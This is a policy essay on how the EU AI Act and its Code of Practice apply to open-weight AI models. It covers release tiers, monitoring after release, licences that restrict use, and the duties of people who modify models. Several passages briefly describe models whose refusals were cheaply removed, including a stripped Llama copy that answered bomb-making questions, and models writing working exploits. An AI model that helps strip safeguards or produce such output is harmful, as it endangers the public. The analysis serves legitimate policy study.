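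Defenders also lost whatever the filtering did remove. The Hugging Face staff who turned to GLM-5.2 in July needed a model that understood attacks, and a version that knew less about hacking might have served them worse. A data filter can't distinguish between a bank's security tester and a thief, because it limits what the model learns before either of them makes a request.

Kimi K3.1 Pro would have complied with a law that only required developers to filter their data, even though its score was almost two and a half times its predecessor's. A better law would require developers to measure the danger that remains after filtering. The Code does this by treating filtering as one example of a safeguard and requiring developers to assess whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

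The remaining danger depends partly on how quickly defenders can use the same model. The Code lists the balance between attack and defence among the things that affect risk. The developer can help defenders by giving them the model first, and the Code's examples of safeguards include withholding the weights at first. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and published the weights on 4 November. In those twelve days, a browser maker with good engineers could have fixed some flaws, but few hospitals could have updated their equipment.

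### When release must wait

Under the Code, a provider must decide in advance what it will consider too dangerous. It must divide each main type of risk into tiers defined by measurable capabilities and explain what safeguards each tier requires. Every provider must cover four types: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over the model. The provider may release the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must hold the model back or restrict it, add safeguards and assess it again.

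The judgement must include a safety margin for abilities that the tests missed, later improvements, and attackers who disable the safeguards. An open release needs a wider margin than a closed one because its developer can't switch off a dangerous feature, as a closed provider can, after discovering that the tests underestimated the risk. The margin has to last for as long as the model is useful to an attacker.

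The Code's main weakness as a limit on open release is that it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. Providers write their own criteria and must justify them to the AI Office. Özcan and colleagues found no common industry standard for deciding when to publish weights, and observed that one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. They also noted that Meta had published its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework. If Meta had signed the Code and the models were covered, it would have had to show such an assessment to the AI Office.

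DeepSeek, which hasn't signed either, published its own rules on 3 December 2026. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news service Yicai, describes them. DeepSeek will test every model it plans to publish with the safeguards of its online service turned off, since those don't come with the weights. It will then place the model in one of three tiers for each area of risk.

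| Tier | How capable the model is in that area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading models that companies offer only through controlled services | Further analysis of the risk, strict safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
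| L3 | At least equal to those leading models | All this, and a documented margin between the remaining risk and the company's limit |

Approval for DeepSeek's online service doesn't count as approval to publish the weights. If the risk is too high, the company can delay the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026).

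The policy's reasoning is much like the Code's, and its four areas of risk are nearly the same. It might help DeepSeek persuade the Commission that the company complies by other means. But the lowest tier depends on what other companies have already published, so it rises whenever somebody releases a stronger model. This is the same problem as with marginal risk. The committee consists of DeepSeek's own people, with outside experts invited when necessary. 刘 doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with their commercial interests.

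The Code also requires a provider to settle its overall safety framework at least two weeks before release, and normally to give the AI Office its report on the model by the day of release. The AI Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released. If it considers the provider to be acting in good faith, the provider may send a short interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 working days later. This extension is reasonable for a closed model, which the provider can still change after the AI Office has read the evaluations, but it makes little sense for an open one, since thousands of people may have copies by then. The AI Office should refuse the extension to any provider that is about to publish weights.

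### Keeping watch without seeing the users

A provider must keep monitoring the risks after release. A provider that publishes open weights can't read users' requests, but the Code suggests other ways to learn how people use the model. The provider can watch code repositories, public forums and known malware for signs of its model. It can also pay people who report flaws, support outside research, and collect reports of users who break the licence's restrictions.

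If the developer also runs the model as a service, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do, it must monitor the model there too. It then sees a sample of real requests and might notice, for example, that many people have started asking for help with a new kind of fraud. The sample will be biased, because those with the most to hide will run their own copies of the model.

Openness makes independent evaluation easier. The Code requires providers to give independent evaluators free access to the model, and publishing the weights can count as access. Outsiders can study an open model for years without asking permission, and they may find dangers that the developer missed. These findings come too late to change the copies already in use, but the developer can use them in its next model, and hospitals and banks can prepare for the dangers.

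Incident reporting is harder to require of an open model's developer, who may never learn that the model was involved in an incident. Under the Code, a provider has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm, starting when it becomes aware of its model's involvement. De Gregorio (2025) points out in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that attacks are difficult to trace to a particular open model because the model's activity leaves no record with the developer and attackers can disable identifying marks in its output.

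The Code partly allows for this. Providers should look through police reports, news and research for incidents, and make it easy for others to report them. They need only give the facts to the best of their knowledge and can record what they don't know. In practice the reports will contain little detail. The Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents in November 2026, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Those companies can search their own records for the answers. If the Commission asked Moonshot what a downloaded copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro had done inside a hospital's network, Moonshot would probably have to get that information from the hospital.

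It is also unclear when monitoring ends. Under the Code, it lasts until the provider retires the model from the market. The developer of an open model could argue that it has retired the model once it deletes the download page, even if thousands of businesses still run the model. A better rule for open releases would tie the duty to how widely people still use the model, as far as the developer can tell from public evidence.

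### Securing weights that will be published

A developer can be required to protect a model's weights before release even if it plans to publish them. The European Commission's *Recital 115* refers to accidental leaks, "unauthorised releases" and theft, and a planned publication is none of these. The Code requires protection only until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

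Before publication, the duty to secure a model protects the developer's chance to decide whether to release it. If thieves copy the model before its evaluation is finished, the developer can no longer keep it out of others' hands by withholding it. RAND, an American research organisation, writes that an attacker with stolen weights would have a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The Code expects developers to guard against insiders and against outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend.

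The duty to guard a model can also continue after a release, because a developer often keeps unpublished versions. One may lack refusals because testers needed it that way, and another may be more capable than the released model. If Moonshot kept a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that scored 90.5% on the hacking test, publishing the filtered version would not justify guarding the kept one less carefully.

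A model is exempt from the Code's security rules if it is less capable than at least one model that anyone can download, on the reasoning that stealing it would be pointless when a better one is free. Each strong open release therefore exempts the developers of weaker models, open or closed, from these rules. But the exemption refers to a model's capabilities in general. A model that is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro at nearly everything might still be better at designing toxins, and the Code doesn't make clear whether its developer still has to protect it.

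De Gregorio, writing about the third draft of the Code, objects that commitments to secure unreleased weights do nothing about the risks after release. The objection also applies to the final text. Once the weights are published, security can at most ensure that the files on the official page haven't been replaced with a sabotaged copy. Nearly all the protection against misuse has to come from the earlier decision about whether to publish the weights, and in what form.

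### Whether the duties favour closed models

Many people who build or use open models think such duties are unfair to them. De Gregorio argues that laws requiring monitoring and control implicitly favour closed models, because they place a disproportionate burden on open developers, who can't see or control later use. By August 2026, more than 270 organisations had signed a letter, hosted by Microsoft, urging the United States to avoid premature restrictions on open weights (EconoTimes, *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits*, 2026). The signatories argued that downloadable models widen access and give users more control.

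Under *Recital 104* of the Act, the four duties depend on a model's capability, whatever its licence. They apply to developers of open and closed models of the same ability, but not to developers of weak open models.

This reply is correct about who has the duties, but it doesn't quite answer the complaint, because the form of release still affects the outcome. Suppose two companies have equally capable models that can write working exploits. The company with a closed model can point to its filters, customer checks and power to suspend accounts, and may reasonably judge the risk acceptable and release the model. The company planning an open release can rely on none of these, so under the same rule it has to wait or remove part of what makes its model useful.

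It is hard to see treating open and closed companies differently as discrimination, because the risks are different. The closed company's safeguards will stop some attackers, and the open company's will stop fewer. A law that ignored this difference would let the open company impose a greater danger on the public than the closed one. The law also treats the closed company's model as dangerous in the wrong hands, so that company must keep guarding its weights long after the open company has stopped.

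A better version of the objection is that, under the Code, a developer assesses whether risks are acceptable but gets no explicit credit for what people gain from an open model. The developer can include some of these benefits in its assessment by estimating how many attacks the model would help defenders prevent. Privacy and independence from a supplier are harder to include, because they don't make attacks less likely. Regulators who ignore these benefits will probably be too strict with models whose dangers are modest.

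The cost of compliance is also a problem, and its scale depends on how many developers the rules cover. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, including Zacherl, wrote that they had assumed it would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the compute threshold within a few years. OpenAI can afford to spend several weeks attacking its own model, but many of the developers who pass the threshold later couldn't, and their models might be no more dangerous than those anyone can already download.

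For such models, the Code has a partial remedy that suits open developers. A provider can skip the outside evaluation and some of the other work if its model is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model" that has already gone through the full process or was on the market before the Code appeared. To make the comparison, the provider generally needs the reference model's weights and a good deal of other information about it. A small company will rarely have these for a rival's closed model, but it could have them for an open one if the original developer published its evaluations along with the weights.

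## Use restrictions in model licences

A developer that publishes a model can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, such as building weapons or harassing people. The developer writes these restrictions once, before release, without needing to know who will download the model or why, and everyone who accepts the licence promises to follow them. These licences usually require anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions, so in theory the restrictions also apply to people the developer has never heard of.

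*Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2020) proposed use restrictions as a legally enforceable complement to legislation. Developers and other stakeholders, such as the people who supplied a system's data, would decide how others could reuse the system. The restrictions can therefore cover conduct that no legislature has banned, but they depend on a private party to enforce them.

### RAIL, Llama and permissive licences

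The best-known licences of this kind are the Responsible AI Licences, or RAIL. They generally let people use, change and share a model but forbid a list of uses. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) quotes one that accompanied Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. That licence bans using the model "to provide medical advice and medical results interpretation".

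*On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) examined 77 clauses from seven licences. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly all the clauses simply prohibited a use instead of attaching conditions to it. Most of the clauses name an activity without mentioning the user's reasons, which suits a developer who will never meet the user. But some clauses depend on the user's intent. The licence for Stable Diffusion 2, for example, forbids spreading false information "with the purpose of harming others", and only the person who spreads it knows the purpose for certain.

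Meta's licences for its Llama models include an acceptable-use policy that bans a range of uses, including violence, harassment and the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice of any profession". A qualified doctor could therefore use Llama to help advise patients, which the Stable Diffusion licence would not allow. Meta has also used its licences to protect its business. The Llama 2 licence barred people from using the model or its output to improve other large language models, and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for a separate licence. In the Llama 3.1 licence, Meta dropped the ban on improving other models but required developers to begin the name of any model derived from Llama 3.1 with "Llama".

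Permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 mainly require people to credit the author and keep the licence notice. They don't restrict what anyone does with the model, so a weapons maker has the same rights as a hospital.

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports that only 0.54% of the model repositories on Hugging Face used an open RAIL licence in September 2022. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (2025) reports that 12.1% of models used RAIL licences and 61.5% used standard open-source licences. The two papers may have counted differently, but RAIL licences spread without displacing permissive ones.

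The companies behind the leading open models of 2026 have mostly favoured permissive terms. Alibaba has released Qwen models under open-source licences with no restrictions on use, DeepSeek and Z.ai used the MIT licence in 2025, and OpenAI chose Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss. Moonshot released Kimi K2 under an MIT licence with an added requirement that very large commercial users display the model's name. It wrote its own licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open model in December 2026. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists that licence under the model's name. A business can't tell from this label what it may do with the model, as it could from "MIT".

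### The conflict with open-source principles

The Open Source Initiative, a nonprofit, maintains the definition of open source that most programmers use. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) lists the definition's ten criteria, including that a licence must not discriminate against "fields of endeavor". A licence that forbids using a model for medical advice or weapons development fails this criterion. RAIL licences contain restrictions of this kind, so they are not open source in this sense, even if the restrictions are sensible.

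The rule has a practical purpose, though it can seem perverse when the field a licence would exclude is biological weapons. A program may contain hundreds of components by different authors. If every author could exclude activities they disapproved of, a hospital would need a lawyer to find out whether it could run the program. Some exclusions would also do harm. Henderson and Lemley argue that blanket bans on using AI for medical diagnosis could be bad for society if they became widespread.

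Defenders of use restrictions can reply that the rule was developed for ordinary software, which is unlikely to help anyone make a pathogen. This seems a fair reason to allow a few narrow exceptions for dangerous models. It is a much weaker reason for a clause against disparaging people, which the Stable Diffusion 2 licence also contains.

Current practice also conflicts with open-source principles over training data. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves "open source" for releases that include training data and code as well as weights. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. By a strict standard, hardly any leading open model is open source, even under an MIT licence. The AI Act uses "free and open-source" more loosely.

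### What the exemption removes

Articles 53(2) and 54(6) of the Act spare some providers of open models the documentation for authorities and for companies that build on the model, as well as the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. (The Act has a separate exemption for open-source systems.)

In its model guidelines, the European Commission says the exemption exists because open models contribute to research and growth, and because a provider that publishes the weights, architecture and usage information has already been transparent. To qualify, the provider must at least explain what kinds of input and output the model handles, what it can and can't do, and how to build it into a system.

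Publishing weights reveals little about the data used to train them, so exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content and have a copyright policy. The policy must include a way to identify and respect copyright holders' reservations of their works from data mining.

The model must also be free of charge. The Commission would refuse the exemption to a developer that lets academics use the model for free but charges businesses, or that offers the model only on its own website and shows advertisements there. Developers can still sell optional services. Moonshot, for example, could sell access to a hosted version of a model without losing the exemption, as long as the weights remained free.

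None of this helps a provider whose model has systemic risk. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters. If it activates about 3.2% of them for each token, as Kimi K2 did, its training would pass 10^25 FLOP after roughly 18.5 trillion tokens, only a fifth more than Kimi K2's total. A model of that size may well fall outside the exemption whatever its licence permits, so licence wording matters most for smaller models.

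### Testing three licences

The Commission's guidelines require a free and open-source licence to grant four rights (paragraphs 76 to 84). A model whose licence lacks any of them doesn't qualify.

| Paragraph | What the Commission requires or allows |
|---|---|
| 79 | Anyone can obtain the model without payment. The provider may verify users for safety or security if it doesn't discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. |
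| 80 | People can use the model without restrictions, apart from terms on attribution and on sharing under the same or comparable terms. |
| 81 | People can alter the model freely. |
| 82 | People can pass it on, even under different terms, subject to limited conditions such as attribution. |
| 83 | Some terms disqualify a licence: research-only or non-commercial use, a ban on distribution, extra licensing above a certain number of users, and separate commercial licences for particular uses. |
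| 84 | The licence must generally permit any purpose, but may include specific safety terms for uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. |

Paragraphs 80 and 84 of the guidelines are hard to reconcile. Paragraph 80 allows only two kinds of restriction on use, neither related to safety, but paragraph 84 allows safety restrictions. Paragraph 84 is most naturally read as an exception, since it would otherwise have no effect. However, the guidelines don't bind the courts, and a judge could decide that a licence that forbids some uses fails to meet recital 102 of the Act, which requires that people be able to "freely" use the model.

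Even if paragraph 84 is an exception, a research-only licence still fails because paragraph 83 explicitly excludes it. A university that releases a general-purpose model on the EU market for research only would therefore have more paperwork than a company that releases the same model without use restrictions.

The Llama 2 licence also fails to qualify for the exemption. Its threshold of 700 million users is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying term, and its ban on using the model to improve other models protected Meta from competitors rather than protecting the public. Removing both terms might not be enough for Llama 3.2, whose licence also forbids people to "intentionally circumvent or remove" safety measures. This restricts how they may alter the model, and paragraph 84 mentions only restrictions on use. A developer might therefore lose the exemption for forbidding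 people to remove a model's refusals, even though their removal is one of the main dangers of open release.

Whether a RAIL licence passes depends on its clauses. Restrictions must be proportionate and rest on objective criteria that don't unfairly target particular groups. A ban on using the model to discriminate unlawfully against job applicants should pass, because it covers a specific activity that threatens fundamental rights. A ban on all medical advice probably wouldn't pass, because it would also stop a hospital from using the model under a doctor's supervision. A ban on disparagement would rule out a harsh restaurant review, which doesn't threaten public safety.

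A provider could lose the exemption over one overly broad clause, because the exemption depends on the licence as a whole. RAIL's requirement to pass the restrictions on is less of a problem, because paragraph 80 permits terms that people must carry over to new versions. A developer that wants both the exemption and some restrictions should therefore keep the list short. It can do this fairly easily by choosing from the 25 standard clauses in the RAIL project's licence generator.

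### Whether the exemption rewards giving up control

The exemption can seem perverse because a developer that forbids no uses qualifies easily, while one that tries to prevent abuse has to argue that its restrictions are proportionate and may end up with more duties.

The exemption covers the duties to provide documents and appoint a representative, so this fault is less serious than it would be if safety testing were also exempt. The Commission's reasoning is mostly sound for those duties, because anyone can examine a published model, whatever uses its licence forbids. A developer can test its model for dangerous abilities without losing the exemption.

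The reasoning applies less well to the duty to appoint a representative. If a developer in Beijing publishes its model's weights under a permissive licence, the AI Office still has no one in Europe to contact.

The restrictions also give developers less control than the complaint assumes, because a developer gives up as much practical control by publishing weights under RAIL as under an MIT licence. User verification seems more promising because the developer could check identities before the download and turn away people it had reason to distrust, but the effect is limited. To keep the exemption, the developer must let verified users redistribute the model, and any of them could soon post it on a site with no identity checks. Verification therefore identifies the first recipients, but doesn't show what they intend or who receives the model next.

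The Commission treats requiring users' personal data in exchange for the model as a kind of payment, unless the developer uses the data only to keep the model secure and makes no money from it. A company that checked users' identities and then sent them advertisements would lose the exemption.

### Who would sue, and for what

The man who downloaded a writing aid to send abusive messages to a former colleague would have broken almost any RAIL licence. To enforce the licence, the model's developer would have to learn about the messages, connect them to its model, find the man and take him to court, quite possibly in another country. It would then have to show what it had lost. The colleague suffered the harm, but she had no contract with him and normally couldn't sue under the licence.

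Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over responsible-use terms by the end of 2024. They considered fake nude images a perfect test case, because people were making them even though the terms for Stable Diffusion and similar models almost always forbade it. The San Francisco City Attorney did sue websites that had adapted open models for this purpose, but relied on public law rather than the licences.

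A developer suing under American law would probably start with copyright. An ordinary software licence works because copying the program without permission is infringement, and anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this works for weights. American copyright requires a human author, and although people choose the data and the training method, an automated process sets the billions of numbers. Weights are also functional, and copyright doesn't protect a method of operation. The developer could compare weights to the ones and zeros of a compiled program, which copyright covers even though nobody writes them by hand, but unlike weights, those are translated from code that a person wrote.

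Henderson and Lemley also consider whether a developer could claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. They are sceptical, since developers mostly gather that data automatically and rarely own it. Copyright probably protects the software that comes with a model, but users can run the weights with other software.

Other research reaches a similar conclusion about weights in EU law. The EU also has a separate right in databases, which the United States lacks. But that right covers collections of items that people can retrieve one by one, which doesn't describe weights very well.

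Paragraph 77 of the Commission's guidelines describes free and open-source licensing as licensing that "makes use of copyright". If model weights have no copyright, a literal reading would mean that no model could qualify as free and open-source. The Commission can hardly intend that, and will presumably judge a licence by its terms, whether or not a court would enforce them.

Contract law is the alternative, but a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who clicks "accept" on Meta's official download page may well have a contract with Meta, but someone who gets the same file from a re-upload with no terms attached does not. An open licence makes such re-uploads likely because it encourages people to share the model.

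American copyright law can also override contracts that recreate rights lawmakers deliberately withheld, though the courts disagree about when. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), one appeals court upheld a ban on commercial use of a database. In 2022 another refused to let Genius, a song-lyrics website, use its terms of use to stop Google from copying its transcriptions. Genius couldn't sue for infringement because it didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim sought control over copying, which copyright law already governs. Henderson and Lemley think responsible-use terms are more likely to survive such challenges than bans on competition, because these terms concern harm to others more than copying. But they expect companies to be more eager to enforce the bans on competition. Many developers may avoid suing because they trained their models on other people's websites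 and don't want precedents that make terms of use easier to enforce.

### What happens to the terms in copies

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from models to the software built on them. They searched GitHub for Python programs that named any of 9,112 popular Hugging Face models, then analysed the code to check that each program ran the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and about 136,000 software projects.

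Of 362,424 links between a model and a project, 35.5% involved a licence conflict. In 84.9% of these conflicts, or about 30% of all links, the model had a machine-learning licence, such as RAIL or Llama, and the project had a permissive licence, such as MIT. Only 0.4% of projects using models with machine-learning licences kept such a licence.

The measured conflict rate depends heavily on the rules for counting conflicts. When Jewitt and colleagues applied the compatibility rules behind the EU's licensing tool to the same links, the rate was only 3.2%. They attribute the difference to the EU rules, which were designed for ordinary software and ignore restrictions on use. That is a good reason to prefer the higher figure, but a conflict isn't necessarily a breach. For example, a developer may put its own code under MIT and have the program fetch the model from Hugging Face, where the original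 licence is still shown. The study also didn't examine whether anyone had used a model for a forbidden purpose.

It does show that the next user is unlikely to see the restrictions. Someone who downloads one of these projects finds an MIT licence and may reasonably conclude that any use is allowed. Much of this seems to be carelessness, since choosing a different licence would have fixed 86.4% of the conflicts.

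People who retrain models also drop restrictions. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) traced licences through families of models on Hugging Face and found that they tended to change from restrictive to permissive as people built new models on old ones. One would expect the opposite if people feared being sued. When licences were ordered so that later ones tended to replace earlier ones, seven of the first eight were Llama, Gemma (Google's open models) or RAIL licences.

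### What restrictions still achieve

Defenders of use restrictions can argue that the restrictions work on people who have something to lose, even if no one could win a lawsuit against a harasser. A bank's lawyers will read the licence before the bank installs a model, and will probably advise against a forbidden use even if they doubt the developer could enforce the ban. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may comply simply to avoid a long and expensive case.

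Restrictions can also give a host a reason to remove a model without a court's involvement. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* reports that Hugging Face took down models relating to Xi Jinping, China's leader, in 2022 and 2023, and that its staff cited a section of the underlying project's licence. The example is not encouraging, because it shows that a host can use its power to remove abusive tools against models about a politician, and it is unclear who asked for the removals. Meta had less success in 2023 with copyright complaints about unofficial copies of Llama, and gave up as the copies multiplied and people began to contest the complaints.

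Some evidence supports the third claim, that restrictions set norms. Henderson and Lemley observe that machine-learning researchers take licence terms seriously, and that some call it stealing to break a ban on training competing models. But norms restrain conscientious people most. The Llama 3.2 ban on removing safety measures has no exception for research, so it could deter a university from testing how easily they can be removed, while a criminal would ignore it.

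Henderson and Lemley would rather have legislatures decide which uses to forbid. California has combined legislation with licence terms. Its AI Transparency Act requires the provider of a generative AI system to make licensees keep the system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A provider that learns a licensee has removed that ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Revoking a licence doesn't disable copies of open weights, but the duty to stop comes from a statute, so it doesn't depend on whether copyright protects the weights or whether the developer can prove a loss. It is less clear whether the duty applies to someone who downloaded the weights from a re-upload and never had a licence that could be revoked.

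## Responsibility of those who modify, host and use the model

A licence depends on a developer who is willing to enforce it, but a statute can bind users directly. Some people think the law should bind only users, punishing harmful uses but not restricting the publication of weights, because only the user has an intention behind a particular request.

### The case for regulating only use

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Howard (2024) argues for regulating the deployment of models but not their release, because weights do nothing until someone runs the model and connects it to something. Release means giving other people the weights and code. Deployment means running a system that uses them, whether for the public or inside the developer's own company.

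People can test a deployed system in the setting where it will be used, check its inputs and outputs, and overrule it. Existing laws already prohibit much of the harm it could do, including theft and some forms of racial profiling. A released model has no specific setting to test it in, and anyone can cheaply change its behaviour by fine-tuning, so no developer can prove in advance that it will stay safe. Howard concludes that a law requiring such proof would end the open release of the most capable models. He compares models to the printing press and to pen and paper, which people can also use for blackmail.

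Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reach a similar position in *AI safety is not a model property* by considering what information a model has. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening something harmful, may mention only an urgent deadline and an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model isn't given, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as filters for incoming mail and lists of malicious websites, to be outside the model. They make an exception for material that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse images. They originally included sexual images made without consent in this exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented.

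This is a good argument against relying on refusals, but a model's abilities still matter. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want outside testers to measure what new models let attackers do, to give defenders early warning. They also judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. That judgment is hard to defend now that GLM-5.3 can turn Firefox fixes into working exploits. Narayanan and Kapoor say developers should morally bear some of the costs of misuse, since developers profit from good uses, but they call the question of legal responsibility "extremely messy".

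Harris (2023), in *How to Regulate Unsecured “Open-Source” AI*, argues against any exemption for open models, since their developers can neither monitor nor recall them. One of his students at Berkeley took 15 minutes to install "Llama 2 Uncensored", a copy of Meta's model without its safety features, on a laptop. It answered questions about making bombs and killing as many people as possible, though not always coherently. Harris, who used to work at Meta, proposes making developers liable for harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse. He would also pause new open releases until developers met safety requirements, and require social networks and suppliers of dangerous materials to improve their defences during the pause.

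Harris looked for rules specific to open models and came to think that nearly all of them should apply to closed models too, though developers of closed models would find it easier to comply. He agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that defences are needed where attacks happen. They disagree mainly about whether open releases should wait for those defences. A pause on open releases in the United States or Europe would achieve less now than in 2023, because most of the strongest open models come from China and people could still download them from elsewhere.

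### A bank and an anonymous attacker

Suppose a bank buys a tool, built on an open model, that decides which customers can have a loan. Credit decisions are on the high-risk list, so from 2 December 2027 the bank will have a deployer's duties. *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche, 2025) summarises these as following the provider's instructions, monitoring the tool, reporting serious incidents to the provider and the authorities, and sharing information about the tool's performance. The bank has an address, records and a reputation, and an authority can inspect and fine it. Regulating use works well here, even though nobody can recall the underlying model.

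Even in this case, regulating only use leaves a gap. If the tool treats some customers unfairly because of a fault in the underlying model, other banks that use the model may have the same problem. Meyers and colleagues point out that the developer of a model without systemic risk has no duty to monitor it after release. The Act also doesn't require that developer and the businesses that build on its model to tell each other about serious incidents. The bank may therefore fix its own tool without the developer hearing of the fault.

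Suppose someone in another country rents a server under a false name, runs GLM-5.3 on it and breaks into the bank. Hacking is already a crime in most countries, so a new offence of hacking with AI would add little. If the attacker would pay €1 million to avoid punishment but has only a one in 10,000 chance of being caught, the threat of punishment deters him no more than a guaranteed €100 fine would. Howard accepts that regulation "can't actually control what people do".

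A defender of the use-only view could reply that the same is true of knives and cars, and that we don't hold their manufacturers responsible for every crime committed with them. This argument is persuasive when each misuse does limited damage, but much less so if one person whom the police can't find could shut down a hospital.

Lawyers and economists often suggest giving a duty to the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm most cheaply. Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, use this principle to defend duties on developers, since one company can then act at the source instead of a thousand companies later. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the same principle when they propose duties for companies that host models. The least-cost avoider probably depends on the harm. A bank is best placed to notice that its loans are unfair, and an email company is best placed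 to stop phishing. But if a model could help someone make a pathogen, the least-cost avoider may be the developer, who can leave the relevant texts out of the training data.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

An attacker may not need to modify a model, because other people publish versions that don't refuse requests or that have new abilities. The Act doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version. In paragraphs 60 to 71 of its model guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is whether the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

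Take the dense model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, which needed about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24. Suppose a small company fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, the length of several hundred long books. The usual formula gives:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (100 × 10^6) = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is 1/50,000 of the threshold. If H100 chips run at half their peak speed, the job takes about 24 chip-hours and costs roughly $50 at $2 per chip-hour. To become a provider, the company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, a third as many as the original developer used, which would cost about $2.4 million.

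A modifier who neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute uses a fixed figure instead, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model has systemic risk and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. The 70-billion-parameter model is below the threshold for systemic risk, so its fixed figure would normally be about 3.3 × 10^22. A third of its real compute is about 63 times higher, so modifiers have a reason to find out how much compute the developer used. The small company would be below the limit either way, since even the lower figure is nearly 800 times the compute it used.

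It is less clear how to treat a merge, in which someone combines the weights of two existing models. Merging takes very little compute, but the Commission includes the compute used to create both models in the merged model's total. If it counted compute for modifications the same way, a hobbyist could become a provider with a few hours' work.

Most modifiers who cross the threshold have fairly light duties. They must document their changes, and have a copyright policy and a training summary for the data they added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the European Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and meet all the safety duties. The Commission says in its FAQ that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", but it expects more of them to do so as people use more compute for modifications.

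A company can also become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. If a developer outside the EU clearly excludes the EU from its release, and a company builds the model into a product it sells there, the Commission treats the company as the model's provider. The company would then have to summarise training data it may never have seen.

### Small changes that make a model dangerous

The compute used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much the modification matters. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or teaching it to use a web browser. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Removing a model's refusals also costs little and leaves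 most of its abilities intact.

Hacker and Holweg describe an organisation that fine-tunes a model with systemic risk on hate speech from an internet forum. If only original developers could be providers, nobody would have to assess the new model's dangers. The original developer didn't make the change, and the duties of deployers wouldn't help, because a chatbot isn't a high-risk system even if it mostly produces hate. Hacker and Holweg conclude that some fine-tuners must count as providers.

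The Commission agrees in principle, but its threshold of a third of the original compute would rarely cover the example, because fine-tuning on hateful posts usually takes far less. The threshold is only an indicator, so the Commission could still argue that a small modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The modifier could reply, with some justification, that the Commission had told those below the threshold they need not be concerned.

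Paragraph 65 suggests that the original provider might also be responsible for smaller modifications. In it, the Commission says the provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification above the threshold will change a model's systemic risk. One could infer that the provider can foresee the effects of many modifications below the threshold, and should therefore allow for them in its own risk assessment. The Commission doesn't say so, and some small changes may be just as hard to predict as large ones. But the inference fits the Code of Practice, which treats the ease of removing safeguards as a source of risk.

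If this is right, the developer of a model with systemic risk must consider small modifications before release but isn't responsible for everything modifiers later do. If the original model doesn't have systemic risk, the chapter on models doesn't require anyone to assess what a small modification might do.

### California's vetoed rule

California came close to adopting a more explicit rule. SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models, would have left the original developer responsible for copies that other people had only lightly modified. Under the June 2024 version, according to Howard, that responsibility would have ended once someone fine-tuned the model with more than 25% of the original training compute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

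For a model that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a 25% threshold would be about 1.6 × 10^24, not far below the EU's 2.1 × 10^24. The important difference is below the threshold, where the original developer would have been responsible for a $50 fine-tune in California, while in the EU possibly nobody is.

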